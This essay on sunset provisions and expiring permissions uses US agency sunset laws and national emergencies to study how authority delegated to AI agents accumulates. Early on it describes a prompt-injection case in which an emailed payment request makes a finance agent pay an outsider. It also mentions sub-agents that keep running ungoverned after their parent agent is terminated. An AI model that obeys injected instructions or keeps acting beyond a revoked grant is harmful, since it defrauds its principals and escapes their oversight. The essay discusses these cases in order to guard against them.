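# Expiring grants and sunset provisions as a remedy for accumulated delegation to AI

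## How small handovers to AI add up, and how a grant can be made to end

An expiring grant is a permission that ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. Legislatures write such dates into laws as sunset provisions, and engineers build them into the digital credentials that let one program use another. Expiring grants might also limit the gradual build-up of authority in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People and institutions hand decisions to these systems in many small steps, each for a decent reason, and seldom reverse them. After a few years the systems may hold more authority than anybody would have agreed to give them all at once.

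Suppose a small online retailer starts using an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and can send messages, change records and make payments through other software as well as produce text. In the first month, the owner lets the agent answer routine mail. Soon it may also approve refunds under a limit and reorder stock when supplies run low. The firm keeps adding about ten permissions a month. Each is sensible because it saves somebody an hour or two a week and looks harmless. Nobody withdraws any of them, since withdrawing a permission that works is a chore with no visible reward. The agent holds about 120 permissions after a year and 360 after three.

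### Why the total matters

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. The owner reviewed the firm's 120 permissions ten at a time, but they make 7,140 pairs, and nobody reviewed those. Most of the pairs are surely harmless, but some are not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmful pair that would fit the firm well. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text from an outsider asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but drops the condition that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The permissions to read mail and to pay suppliers were each reasonable, but together they gave any stranger who knew the firm's e-mail address a way to take its money,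 which no one had approved.

Information adds up in the same way. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location, a mailbox and a list of contacts can work out relationships that no single source reveals. Permissions also grow after they are granted. In their review, Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to e-mail, files or payments, and tool providers who change what an existing tool does. In both cases the agent can do more even though nobody has released new code. The researchers recommend a new approval each time.

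Once the agent approves refunds, the clerk who used to do it moves to other work, and by the third year the firm might struggle to take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "accumulated delegation" to discuss this kind of loss across whole societies. People and institutions transfer decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each transfer could be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions, revise objectives or change how they use the systems. Importantly for any remedy, the paper adds that delegation alone does not disempower anyone as long as people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

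Accumulated delegation is the total authority handed over through many grants, each minor on its own. It can build up quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of AI research and development work that AI led at the AI developer Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

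The best-known statement of the worry at the scale of a civilization is *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "gradual disempowerment". *Position* argues that even incremental improvements in AI can erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any system rebelling. It contrasts this with the sudden takeover that much writing on AI safety describes.

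Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that keep large social systems roughly in line with what people want. Explicit controls include voting and consumer choice. Implicit controls exist because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens to staff its offices and pay its taxes has a reason to look after them. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if citizens keep all their legal rights. Losses of influence in one domain then lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behavior. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

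80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from an organization that gives career advice, mainly uses competition to explain why people would let this happen even if AI systems do as they are told. In its scenario, a financial firm adopts AI trading and beats its human rivals, so the rivals adopt it too. The early adopters see this as success rather than loss. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price drops because the systems had the better strategy. Officials also find that they no longer understand the software behind key services well enough to change it.

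Delegation accumulates in these stories for two reasons, and an end date helps more with the first. The first is inattention. The firm's owner would happily withdraw a third of the permissions but never gets round to it, and an end date addresses that directly. The second is competitive pressure. The board does consider the question, but saying no would put it at too great a disadvantage. An end date only makes the board consider the question again, and it will probably reach the same decision under the same pressure.

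The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose fall into four groups in the 80,000 Hours overview:

- measuring how much influence humans and AI systems have, and watching for warning signs
- limiting AI influence through mandatory human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms
- strengthening human control through sturdier democratic processes, AI that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent human interests
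- research on aligning whole societies of humans and AI systems, rather than one system at a time

The list does not include time limits on authority. Monitoring comes closest, since it would at least show how much authority has been delegated in total, but it would not withdraw any. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares delegation to AI with the US Congress's delegation to government agencies, which know more than the legislators who created them and may drift from their purpose. Caputo draws five lessons from administrative law, including that a grant should be specific and limited, that some matters may be unfit for delegation at all, and that agencies must give their true reasons. None of the five concerns sunset provisions, although legislatures do put end dates on agencies.

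*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, noting that such accounts assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. Other objections collected by 80,000 Hours are that advanced AI would help people handle the problem, that systems which do not scheme are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe, and that a world under benign AI management might not be a catastrophe. End dates are worth considering whether or not these critics are right, because a firm has a problem if access to its inbox also leads to its bank account.

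### The parts of a grant

A principal is the person or body that gives authority to another and can take it back. In the example, the principal is the firm's owner. (Computer-security writers often use the word more broadly; Surapani and colleagues also count agents and tools as principals.) A grant is one act by which the principal gives an agency, a program or an AI system authority to do or decide something. The refund permission is one grant, and the agent holds 120 grants at the end of the first year.

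An expiring grant runs for a limited time, called its term. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two stated times, after which the delegation "expires naturally". If nobody renews the grant, it lapses. A renewal extends it for another term. The renewal is automatic if a machine or a standing rule extends the grant without a new decision by the principal.

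*Overlaying Governance* (2026), which classifies the ways a person can delegate to an agent, treats a time limit as a special case of conditional delegation. A grant might hold only if the customer is in the European Union, or only before 1 March. This is formally correct, but in practice time is an unusual condition because a date arrives whether or not anybody is paying attention. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes a different scheme, in which permission to operate a high-risk AI system continues until an authority revokes or suspends it because of a material incident, evidence that proves inaccurate or incomplete, changes to the system beyond its approved scope, or new regulatory thresholds. This suits dangers that produce visible signs, but the firm's 360 permissions may never produce an incident, in which case nothing would trigger their revocation or suspension.

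Stakes can also help decide which grants need close control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents hold standing permissions by default for routine tasks that matter little and are easy to reverse, and would make permissions adapt to risk in fields such as healthcare. It also calls for continuous validation and automated revocation. This is a sensible way to use scarce attention. But nearly every task the small firm hands over is routine, minor and reversible on its own, so a rule applied to each grant separately could leave most of them without close control.

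### What happens when nobody acts

The usual alternative to expiry is periodic review, a scheduled check of grants that continue unless the reviewer ends them. Suppose the refund permission comes up every January. The owner can keep it, narrow it or end it under either arrangement. The only formal difference is that if the owner does nothing, the permission continues under periodic review but ends under expiry.

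| On the set date the principal… | Expiring grant | Expiring grant with automatic renewal | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| decides to keep the grant | continues | continues | continues |
| decides to end the grant | ends | ends | ends |
| does nothing | **ends** | continues | continues |

The table also shows why automatic renewal should have its own name. A grant that renews automatically has a term and an end date on paper, but in the bottom row it behaves like a grant under review.

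The typical mistake under expiry is losing a grant the firm still wanted, as when the permission to reorder stock lapses while the owner is on holiday and the warehouse runs empty. Under review, the firm tends to keep grants it has forgotten, such as a generous refund limit from a Christmas sale that still applies in July. Which mistake is worse depends on the grant. Given the term and the share of grants that people renew, one can calculate how many of the 360 would remain in force under each default.

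The right term is also hard to set. Surapani and colleagues point out that a credential may outlast its task or expire halfway through it, and that a call that was proper as the first step of a job may be improper as the fiftieth. Shorter terms reduce stale authority but increase the number of approval requests. People who face too many requests tire of them and tick a box that approves everything from then on, which recreates the standing permission.

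Derived authority, meaning the orders, permissions or credentials issued under a grant, can outlast the grant itself. Suppose the firm's agent ​used its permission to reorder stock to set up a monthly delivery from a supplier. If the permission lapses in June, the deliveries still continue in July. Software created under a grant can also keep acting after the grant ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that launches sub-agents and gives them tasks. When someone terminates the first agent, the sub-agents keep running, unseen and ungoverned.

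Several proposals would close this gap by making the end of a grant also end the permissions derived from it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, and that the expiry of an underlying instrument can trigger revocation. Where a full stop would cause significant loss, the agent's scope would narrow instead. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents that act inside a person's online accounts, holds that the user should know from the start how long access lasts, and that revocation should also halt automated actions still waiting to run. An ordinary end date on a permission does none of this unless somebody builds it in.

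### Sunsets on authority and sunsets on regulation

The phrase "sunset clause for AI" can refer to two opposite things. A sunset on authority given to an AI system ends that authority on a set date unless someone renews it, so inaction favors the principal who granted it. A sunset on a law that regulates AI removes a restriction, so inaction favors the companies that build or use the systems.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) compares the instruments through which governments let people contest decisions made with AI, and concludes that the form of the instrument determines how long a protection lasts. Statutes take a long time to pass but are durable, while Canada's protection rests on a directive that the executive can amend. Statutory duties can still be delayed. The European Union put its duties into legislation, and a later regulation deferred those for stand-alone high-risk systems to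 December 2, 2027. None of these measures sets a date on which an AI system's authority ends.

When a law both permits something and sets conditions on it, the same sunset clause can have different effects depending on the earlier law. For example, an act might permit driverless taxis under certain conditions and expire after five years. If the earlier law banned such taxis, they must leave the road when the act expires. If the earlier law did not mention them, they can keep driving without the conditions.

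### Three questions for every case

Statutes, hospitals, computer networks and phone settings can all grant authority that expires. These arrangements differ in almost every detail, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. **What happens by default?** The date may end the grant, or a machine or standing rule may extend it whenever nobody objects.
2. **Who renews, and on what information?** An owner who remembers why the refund limit exists is in a different position from a clerk with forty renewals on one screen and a usage report that the agent wrote.
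3. **What stays in force after a lapse?** Standing orders, sub-agents and credentials may carry on, and the people who once did the work may no longer be there to take it back.

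## American laws that end an agency's powers unless legislators renew them

American state legislatures have put end dates on their agencies for fifty years. They were responding to a problem much like the small retailer's. A legislature sets up a board to license dentists and gives it a few powers. Later legislatures add more, and hardly anybody has a reason to ask whether the state still needs the board.

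In the 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*, the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, which would limit how long laws last. Lowi recalls in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset* that the reform group Common Cause took up the idea in the 1970s under a catchier name, sunset legislation. He disliked the reformers' aim of a smaller and more efficient government, since his own purpose was "not at all to reduce the government". He objected to vague statutes, which give an agency broad power without guidelines and leave policy to whichever interest groups bargain best. An end date would force legislators to rewrite the law, and after ten years of use they would have a better idea of what to write. Sunset laws have therefore been meant from the start both to reduce the number of grants and to improve them, and they have done more to improve them.

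Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015), a survey for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Texas followed in 1977, and by 2014 only Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota had never had such a law. In a research summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, the economist Ryan Quandt writes that enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s and that several states repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits. An audit checks an agency without threatening to close it, so the states that switched moved from expiry to periodic review. Baugus and Bose count five repeals, and Florida gave up its law in 2011. Still, they list 33 states with some standing form of sunset review in 2010.

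The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause, which sets an expiration date in one statute, from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies on a rotating calendar and requires someone to review each agency before its date.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas writes an abolition date into an agency's statute, usually twelve years ahead. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes what happens in the two years before that date.

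In September of an odd-numbered year, the agencies due for review submit self-evaluation reports in which they describe their programs, supply performance data and identify their own problems. The commission's staff then examines each agency, takes confidential comments from anyone who wants to give them, and publishes a report with recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing at which the agency responds to the staff report and outsiders testify. It votes on its own recommendations at a second meeting.

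The recommendations go into a bill, which both chambers must pass and the governor can veto. If the bill becomes law, the agency normally gets another twelve years. If it fails, the agency is abolished, though it may keep operating for up to a year while it winds up its business. This wind-down period is sensible, and the retailer's reordering permission did not have one.

The staff first asks whether Texas still needs the agency, then applies sixteen criteria in every review. One covers duties the agency performs without statutory authority, which is a direct check on growth that nobody approved. Another now covers whether the agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them, and how they affect its work. The AI criterion is useful, but twelve years is a long time between reviews. At the retailer's rate of ten new permissions a month, an agency would add 1,440 in that time.

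Texas's sunset calendar covers 134 bodies, or about 22 in each two-year cycle. The state cannot use the sunset process to abolish some of them, including its river authorities and the agencies created by its constitution, although it still reviews them.

Legislators can also postpone an agency's abolition date before it arrives. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature moved the Juvenile Justice Department's date from 2027 to 2031 and ordered a limited-scope review in the meantime. Such an extension still requires a vote, but it lets the agency continue past its original date without the full review that the date was meant to prompt.

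### What happened when the dates came

Sunset bills for the Texas Lottery Commission and the Texas Ethics Commission both failed in 2025, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). The Lottery Commission had an abolition date, and Texas abolished it. The Ethics Commission is subject to periodic review but exempt from abolition, so it continued, with its next review due in twelve years.

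The comparison is imperfect because the lottery agency had made a series of missteps, and legislators passed a separate law to deal with its work rather than just letting the date pass. That law also shows that an agency's powers can largely survive a lapse. Texas still has a state lottery, now run by the Department of Licensing and Regulation. Legislators banned the courier services that sell lottery tickets, capped the number of tickets in a single purchase and ordered another review for 2028-29. They got rid of the agency but kept most of its authority on tighter terms, which Lowi would probably have counted as a success.

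Of the twelve bodies under review in that cycle, Texas could have abolished only three. The legislature renewed the prison department for another twelve years. It also continued the Department of Information Resources, but moved its cybersecurity work to a new Texas Cyber Command. In the previous cycle, the legislature had passed all 15 sunset bills, covering 21 bodies, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Implementation of 2023 Sunset Recommendations* (2025).

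The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that in 603 reviews since 1977, Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their functions. The commission gives no total for those that continued. If each abolition came from a separate review, 7% of reviews ended in outright abolition, 9% in a transfer or merger, and 84% with the agency continuing. But the agencies that continued were seldom left unchanged. Since 2001, four in five of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law.

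Other states vary a lot. Baugus and Bose collected recent results from eleven of them:

| State | Years | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington and Hawaii | 2007–2014 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
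| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 2007–2014 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All eleven | | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for most of the abolished agencies because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share of reviewed agencies that were abolished falls to about 11%. If 89% of agencies survive each review and reviews come every twelve years, half of the original agencies would still exist after about seventy years, which makes this a very slow way to reduce the number of grants in force.

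Agencies that survive review are often changed, though. In a sample of 15 sunset reports that Baugus and Bose admit was unscientific, seven ended in renewal with significant changes, five in renewal without them, two in abolition and one in a deferred decision. A state can also abolish a board but keep regulating the occupation. A 2002 review of Maryland's electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, found that the state should continue to regulate them but that too few remained to support their own board. Maryland closed the board and gave its work to a committee under the Board of Nursing.

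### Why legislators keep a tool that closes so little

Baugus and Bose estimate that a sunset review takes several hundred to several thousand hours for each board, spread over staff, legislators and the agency itself. If the aim is to close agencies, the results seem too small to justify that work, and many states evidently thought so. Earlier research gave them little reason to continue. A 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than states without them, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

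A Nevada study was more favorable, estimating that sunset reviews in Texas saved about $784 million over 27 years and cost $29 million. Such figures depend on estimates of what each change would save, often made by people with an interest in the answer. Baugus and Bose suggest that these savings and the null result could both be real if wasteful states adopted sunset laws and the laws then brought their spending down to the average. That is possible, but the same reasoning would explain away almost any null result.

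Baugus and Bose found only weak evidence that sunset dates serve mainly to attract favors. They had expected more, because a profession that depends on its licensing board has good reason to donate to legislators who might close the board. Of the 25 states with usable information, only one had a sunset committee that was more partisan than its legislature and included legislative leaders.

Their preferred explanation is that sunset dates give legislators bargaining power. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and the agency drifts toward the governor's preferences. Most state legislators work part time and know much less about the agency than its staff does. Legislators control the budget, but a small board usually sits inside a large department, and nobody believes they would defund the whole department to discipline the board. A sunset date lets them threaten the board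 alone. The Texas senator Carl Parker said that under the threat of sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". Legislators must occasionally carry out the threat to keep it believable, as Texas did when it let its dental licensing board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

A sunset law can work even if few agencies are abolished, because agencies may behave better as their expiry date approaches and then earn renewal. But an ineffective law would also lead to few abolitions, as agencies learned how to get through reviews. The changes legislators attach to renewals are better evidence of whether the law works, and in Texas those changes are substantial.

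The retailer would have much less leverage than legislators do. Officials want to keep their agency, so they answer questions and offer concessions as the expiration date approaches. A permission to approve refunds has no staff whose jobs depend on it. The company that sells the AI agent might make concessions to keep a large customer, but it would be unlikely to make them for one permission among 360. Most of the benefit would have to come from the lapses themselves, or from making the owner think about each renewal.

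### An estimate that sunset laws make states much richer

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt published a far more favorable result in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025. They used data on American states from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished three kinds of sunset law. Agency-based laws end agencies, rule-based laws end the regulations that agencies write, and executive-led laws rest on a governor's order. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise in real output per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years.

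The main method is difference-in-differences. If output per head rose by $12,000 in states that adopted a law and by $3,000 over the same years in states that did not, the estimated effect of the law is the $9,000 difference. Jones and Quandt used a version that handles staggered starts because states adopted their laws in different years. Any such estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would have grown in parallel without the law, at least after adjusting for measured differences between them.

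They also used synthetic controls. For Tennessee, this means constructing an artificial Tennessee from a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen so that its output tracked the real state's before the law, and then checking whether the two diverged afterwards.

An effect of 27% is very hard to believe. Over ten years, it would add about 2.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per head, which has averaged around 2% a year over the long run. The law would have more than doubled the growth rate, and since the gains taper after five years, growth would have been even faster in the early years. The known effects of the laws are far too small to explain this. The Texas commission credits the sunset process with $1.1 billion in savings and revenue gains since 1985, or about $35 for each person now living in the state. Removing a bad licensing rule could be worth more to the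 economy than to the treasury, but Texas has closed only 42 agencies and programs outright in almost half a century.

The summary itself reports small or even negative effects for some groups of adopting states. When Jones and Quandt dropped states that lacked a good match, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", which suggests that a few states drive the largest estimates. The size of the reported effect also differs between accounts of the study. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026), the public deposit of the study's data and code, gives a rise of $14,000 per person, or 59.8 percent. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives a range of 27 to 60 percent.

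Quandt is chief economist and director of research at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws and had already argued for them in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). The study may still be right, and anyone can rerun its analysis from the deposited files, but Quandt's affiliation is one more reason to wait until someone else has done so. I think the most likely explanation is that adopting states were growing for other reasons, though I would give up that guess if a simpler explanation covered every adopter.

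 Alaska, Louisiana and Texas, for example, all have sunset laws and all produce oil, whose price rose steeply in the 1970s.

The Tennessee result is smaller and easier to believe. Since 1991, administrative rules in Tennessee have expired within a year of their issue unless the legislature renews them, and the state also reviews its agencies. Output per head ended up about $3,000 higher than in the artificial Tennessee, and the gap persisted. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put end dates on rules, showed gains that could not be distinguished from chance, and Idaho acted too recently to judge. Only one of the four states showed a clear gain, so there is a serious possibility that Tennessee's result was luck.

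The timing of repeals may be the most useful part of the study. Quandt thinks agency sunsets mostly clear a backlog, with the first round of reviews removing unneeded agencies and later rounds becoming routine as agencies learn to survive them. This fits the history of repeal, and the same could easily happen in the retailer's firm. The owner might drop a third of the 360 permissions at the first renewal but would probably approve renewals with little scrutiny by the fourth. Quandt recommends requiring an affirmative vote for every renewal, with no automatic extensions.

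### Old statutes and new uses

Congress has mostly avoided general sunset laws. *Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker, 2020) argues that Congress should put end dates on more of the powers it gives to federal agencies. This argument resembles the concern about accumulated delegation.

They accept that Congress has good reasons to delegate, since agencies know more than legislators and can act faster. But a grant of power stays in force long after the people who made it have left, and agencies use it for purposes those people never considered. When the Federal Communications Commission first tried to regulate how internet providers treat traffic, it relied on a 1934 statute that Congress had last revised substantially in 1996, before Wi-Fi or Google. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, whose basic structure dates from 1970. Congress last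 made major changes to that act in 1990 and did not expressly address greenhouse gases in them.

An agency in this position may be doing something that the old Congress did not foresee and the present Congress would not approve. The same thing happens on a small scale when a provider adds functions to a tool that the retailer approved last year.

Adler and Walker argue that the usual remedies miss the problem because they address how much power Congress delegates rather than how long ago it did so. The Supreme Court can strike down a delegation that lacks an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but it last did so in the 1930s. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new regulation by simple majority if the president agrees, and Congress used it on 14 major rules from the end of the Obama administration. Canceling a regulation, however, leaves the agency's old grant of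 power in place.

Regular reauthorization would address the problem of old grants of power by requiring legislators to review how an agency had used its power and decide whether to renew it. They could also update the terms. Because Congress tends to put off such work, Adler and Walker suggest incentives such as sunset provisions or "hammer" provisions, which impose an unwelcome consequence if Congress fails to act.

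They do not propose a sunset for everything. In some fields, they write, Congress may well decide that the burdens of compulsory reauthorization outweigh its benefits. This seems right, and it matters for AI as well. Letting a power to inspect aircraft lapse is a different sort of mistake from letting a power to subsidize a crop lapse, and a single rule would be wrong for at least one of them.

### Whether Congress could keep up

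Pierce (2020), in *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity*, agrees with almost all of this and adds that presidents also stretch old grants of power. President Trump's first-term tariffs, for instance, relied on trade law from 1962. But Pierce believes Congress can no longer renew and revise major statutes, and so expects that the powers would expire without replacement, leaving the federal government no means of dealing with air pollution or immigration.

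The reasons are partly constitutional and partly political. A bill needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. Legislation therefore requires compromise between the parties, which polarization has made rare. Pierce also doubts that Congress would write good replacements. In 1958 it banned any pesticide residue in processed food if the pesticide caused cancer in animals. Thirty years later, the ban had become nonsensical because laboratories could detect traces far too small to matter. In 1978 Congress replaced a regulator's duty to set "just and reasonable" gas prices with its own list of permitted prices for a dozen categories of gas. A shortage followed, then a glut, and prices ranged from 45 cents to 9 dollars a unit.

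These examples also count against Lowi. Clear, detailed statutes can age worse than vague ones because an agency cannot adapt them. But these laws would have benefited from an end date.

In their article, Adler and Walker already partly answer the charge that Congress is incapable of acting. They examine eight cases in which Congress does reauthorize, including the Federal Aviation Administration, the Export-Import Bank and the farm bill. They also attribute inaction partly to incentives. Legislators neglect old statutes because neglect has no consequences for them, and a date on which something stops would change that. Pierce agrees that incentives matter but thinks a sunset date is too weak to overcome polarization.

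The dispute is about what should happen to agencies' powers when Congress cannot agree. Without end dates, all the powers continue, including outdated ones, whereas powers with end dates lapse even if they are still needed. An end date doesn't make whoever granted the powers any better at deciding whether to renew them. The retailer's owner, with 360 renewals to consider and a business to run, has a similar problem, but can renew a grant without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

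### Programs that outlive their authorization

Congress already misses many renewal deadlines. Many federal programs have both an enabling law, which creates the program and says how it works, and an authorization of appropriations, which gives guidance on how much money Congress should provide, often for a fixed number of years. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office identified 1,447 authorizations that had expired before 2026. It could link 512 of them to 2026 funding, which totaled $494 billion.

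The number of expired authorizations is growing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and expiring authorizations of appropriations* (2021) counted 1,068 and linked 402 of them to $432 billion. The office estimated that 49% of those in its 2024 count had expired at least ten years before. The oldest dated from 1980.

Very little happens when one of these dates passes. The enabling law stays in force, so the agency keeps its powers. House and Senate rules may prevent members from considering funding for a program without a current authorization, but both chambers have often waived or suspended those rules. The Clean Air Act, Adler and Walker's leading example of an outdated grant, has had an end date for decades, with no effect. Its authorization ran out in 1998, as they mention in a footnote, and Congress has not renewed it since.

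Pierce can fairly cite these figures as evidence that Congress doesn't renew on time. They are weaker evidence of what Congress would do if a missed date actually closed a program, because legislators who know the money will continue have no reason to hurry. Congress also votes on most of this money every year, but that vote sets the amount and leaves the agency's powers unchanged. Surveillance powers that do end without a vote are a harder test of Congress.

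When a grant expires, the agent has to lose the actual ability to use it. If the agent's permission to issue refunds for the retailer expires but the payment system still accepts its requests, the agent can go on issuing refunds and the date serves only as a reminder to the firm.

### The end dates ordered in 2025

President Trump tried to impose end dates on a large scale with Executive Order 14270, signed on April 9, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025) announced that ten agencies and subagencies would insert a one-year expiration date into existing energy regulations. Agencies would extend those that served American interests, and the rest would expire by September 30, 2026.

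The order sunsets regulations rather than an AI system's authority. In the vocabulary of grants, regulations are derived authority, because an agency makes them using power Congress gave it. Adler and Walker would put the end date on that power. The order puts it only on the rules, so an agency could let a regulation lapse and write a new one the next year.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission and gas pipelines, put an end date on 53 regulations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations*. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025) describes these regulations as outdated, unneeded or duplicative, and says the list leaves out the commission's more significant ones. The sunset rule took effect on December 5, 2025, and the regulations expire a year later. The commission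 removed one regulation from the list after an objection.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's conditional sunset dates took effect on January 8, 2026, with one provision withdrawn. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) explains that the regulations on the commission's list will expire on January 8, 2027.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) got the least far. Published on May 29, it would have put one-year end dates on 21 parts of the department's regulations, on subjects ranging from research misconduct to the protection of contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. The department used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, which requires an agency to withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based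 Regulating*, one commenter pointed out that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised. After receiving significant objections, the department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect. An identical proposal is still pending.

So none of the three agencies had set its regulations to expire by the White House's deadline of September 30, 2026. Where end dates did take effect, officials had chosen which regulations received them, and at the energy commission they chose the least important, as one would expect when the people who hold authority also decide which parts of it should end. In Tennessee, by contrast, every new rule gets an end date, and nobody in the agency can exempt any of them.

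The Energy Department's version would also have let the Secretary of Energy extend any regulation by written decision, for up to five years at a time and as often as the Secretary liked. The head of the agency would therefore have decided whether its own regulations continued, whereas a Texas agency has to persuade the legislature that created it to renew it.

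## Emergency powers and Section 702 surveillance

The Energy Department's plan to let its Secretary extend the department's own regulations has a much larger precedent. Under a 1976 law, the president decides every year whether to continue each national emergency and the powers that come with it, and presidents have nearly always renewed them. Congress kept the equivalent decision for itself when it created the Section 702 surveillance program. It has found renewal hard, and in June 2026 it let the authority lapse.

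### Ninety-one emergencies

Well over a hundred provisions of American law give the president extra powers during a national emergency. The president can, for example, freeze foreign property or suspend wage rules on federal construction, as George W. Bush did for the area hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Before 1976, an emergency continued until someone ended it, and usually no one did. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found four declarations still in force, the oldest from the bank failures of 1933.

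Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice of continuation in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress. The notice extends the emergency for another year, and nobody has to approve it.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table from a law and policy institute, lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Their outcomes were as follows:

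| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| In force, with at least one renewal | 44 |
| In force, in its first year | 3 |
| President ended it | 32 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Lapsed | 5 |
| Over a year old, with no renewal or ending on record | 6 |
| Total | 91 |

The six unclear cases include the emergencies behind the February 2025 tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Some of the six may have lapsed, and others may draw on a broader emergency that the president renewed.

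Lapses are rare. At one renewal a year, presidents have renewed the 44 older emergencies about 590 times, and only five emergencies have lapsed. Even if all six unclear cases also lapsed, fewer than one in fifty renewal dates passed with a lapse. For the state sunset reviews the share was about one in five, although those reviews happen much less often.

The anniversary seems to prompt presidents to think about emergencies they no longer want. Of the 33 emergencies that were deliberately ended, ten ended on an anniversary or in the week before one. Random timing would produce fewer than one on average. Joe Biden ended the Zimbabwe emergency two days before its 21st anniversary. Some presidents, though, may have already decided to end an emergency and waited for a convenient date. At least nine of the 33 endings also changed less than they seem to, because the same order declared or amended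 another emergency on a related subject.

With those allowances, the end date probably explains why between five and fifteen emergencies have ended since 1979. That helps, but the number of emergencies in force has still grown from four to 47.

### Renewals after several decades

The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for the 47th time on November 3, 2026. Its one-sentence justification is that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. That may be a good reason, but the president does not have to say which powers the emergency still supports, how often officials use them, or what conditions would end it.

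Some renewals are harder to explain. In 2003 President Bush declared an emergency to protect a development fund for Iraq. President Obama ended the order's substantive provisions in May 2014 but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it twelve times since. In April 2025 President Trump declared an emergency to impose worldwide tariffs. He ended certain tariff actions on February 20, 2026, but renewed the emergency a month later. A president loses nothing by keeping an emergency in place and might find it useful later, so a president who is unsure will renew it.

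Some of the five lapses ended obsolete emergencies. One was a second Iran emergency, declared in April 1980. President Carter revoked its prohibitions the next January but left the emergency in place. Another covered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and two came from 2020 orders on power-grid equipment and critical minerals. The fifth protected Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. It expired in June 2013, but a new emergency had already covered the same property for a year, so the expiry made no practical difference.

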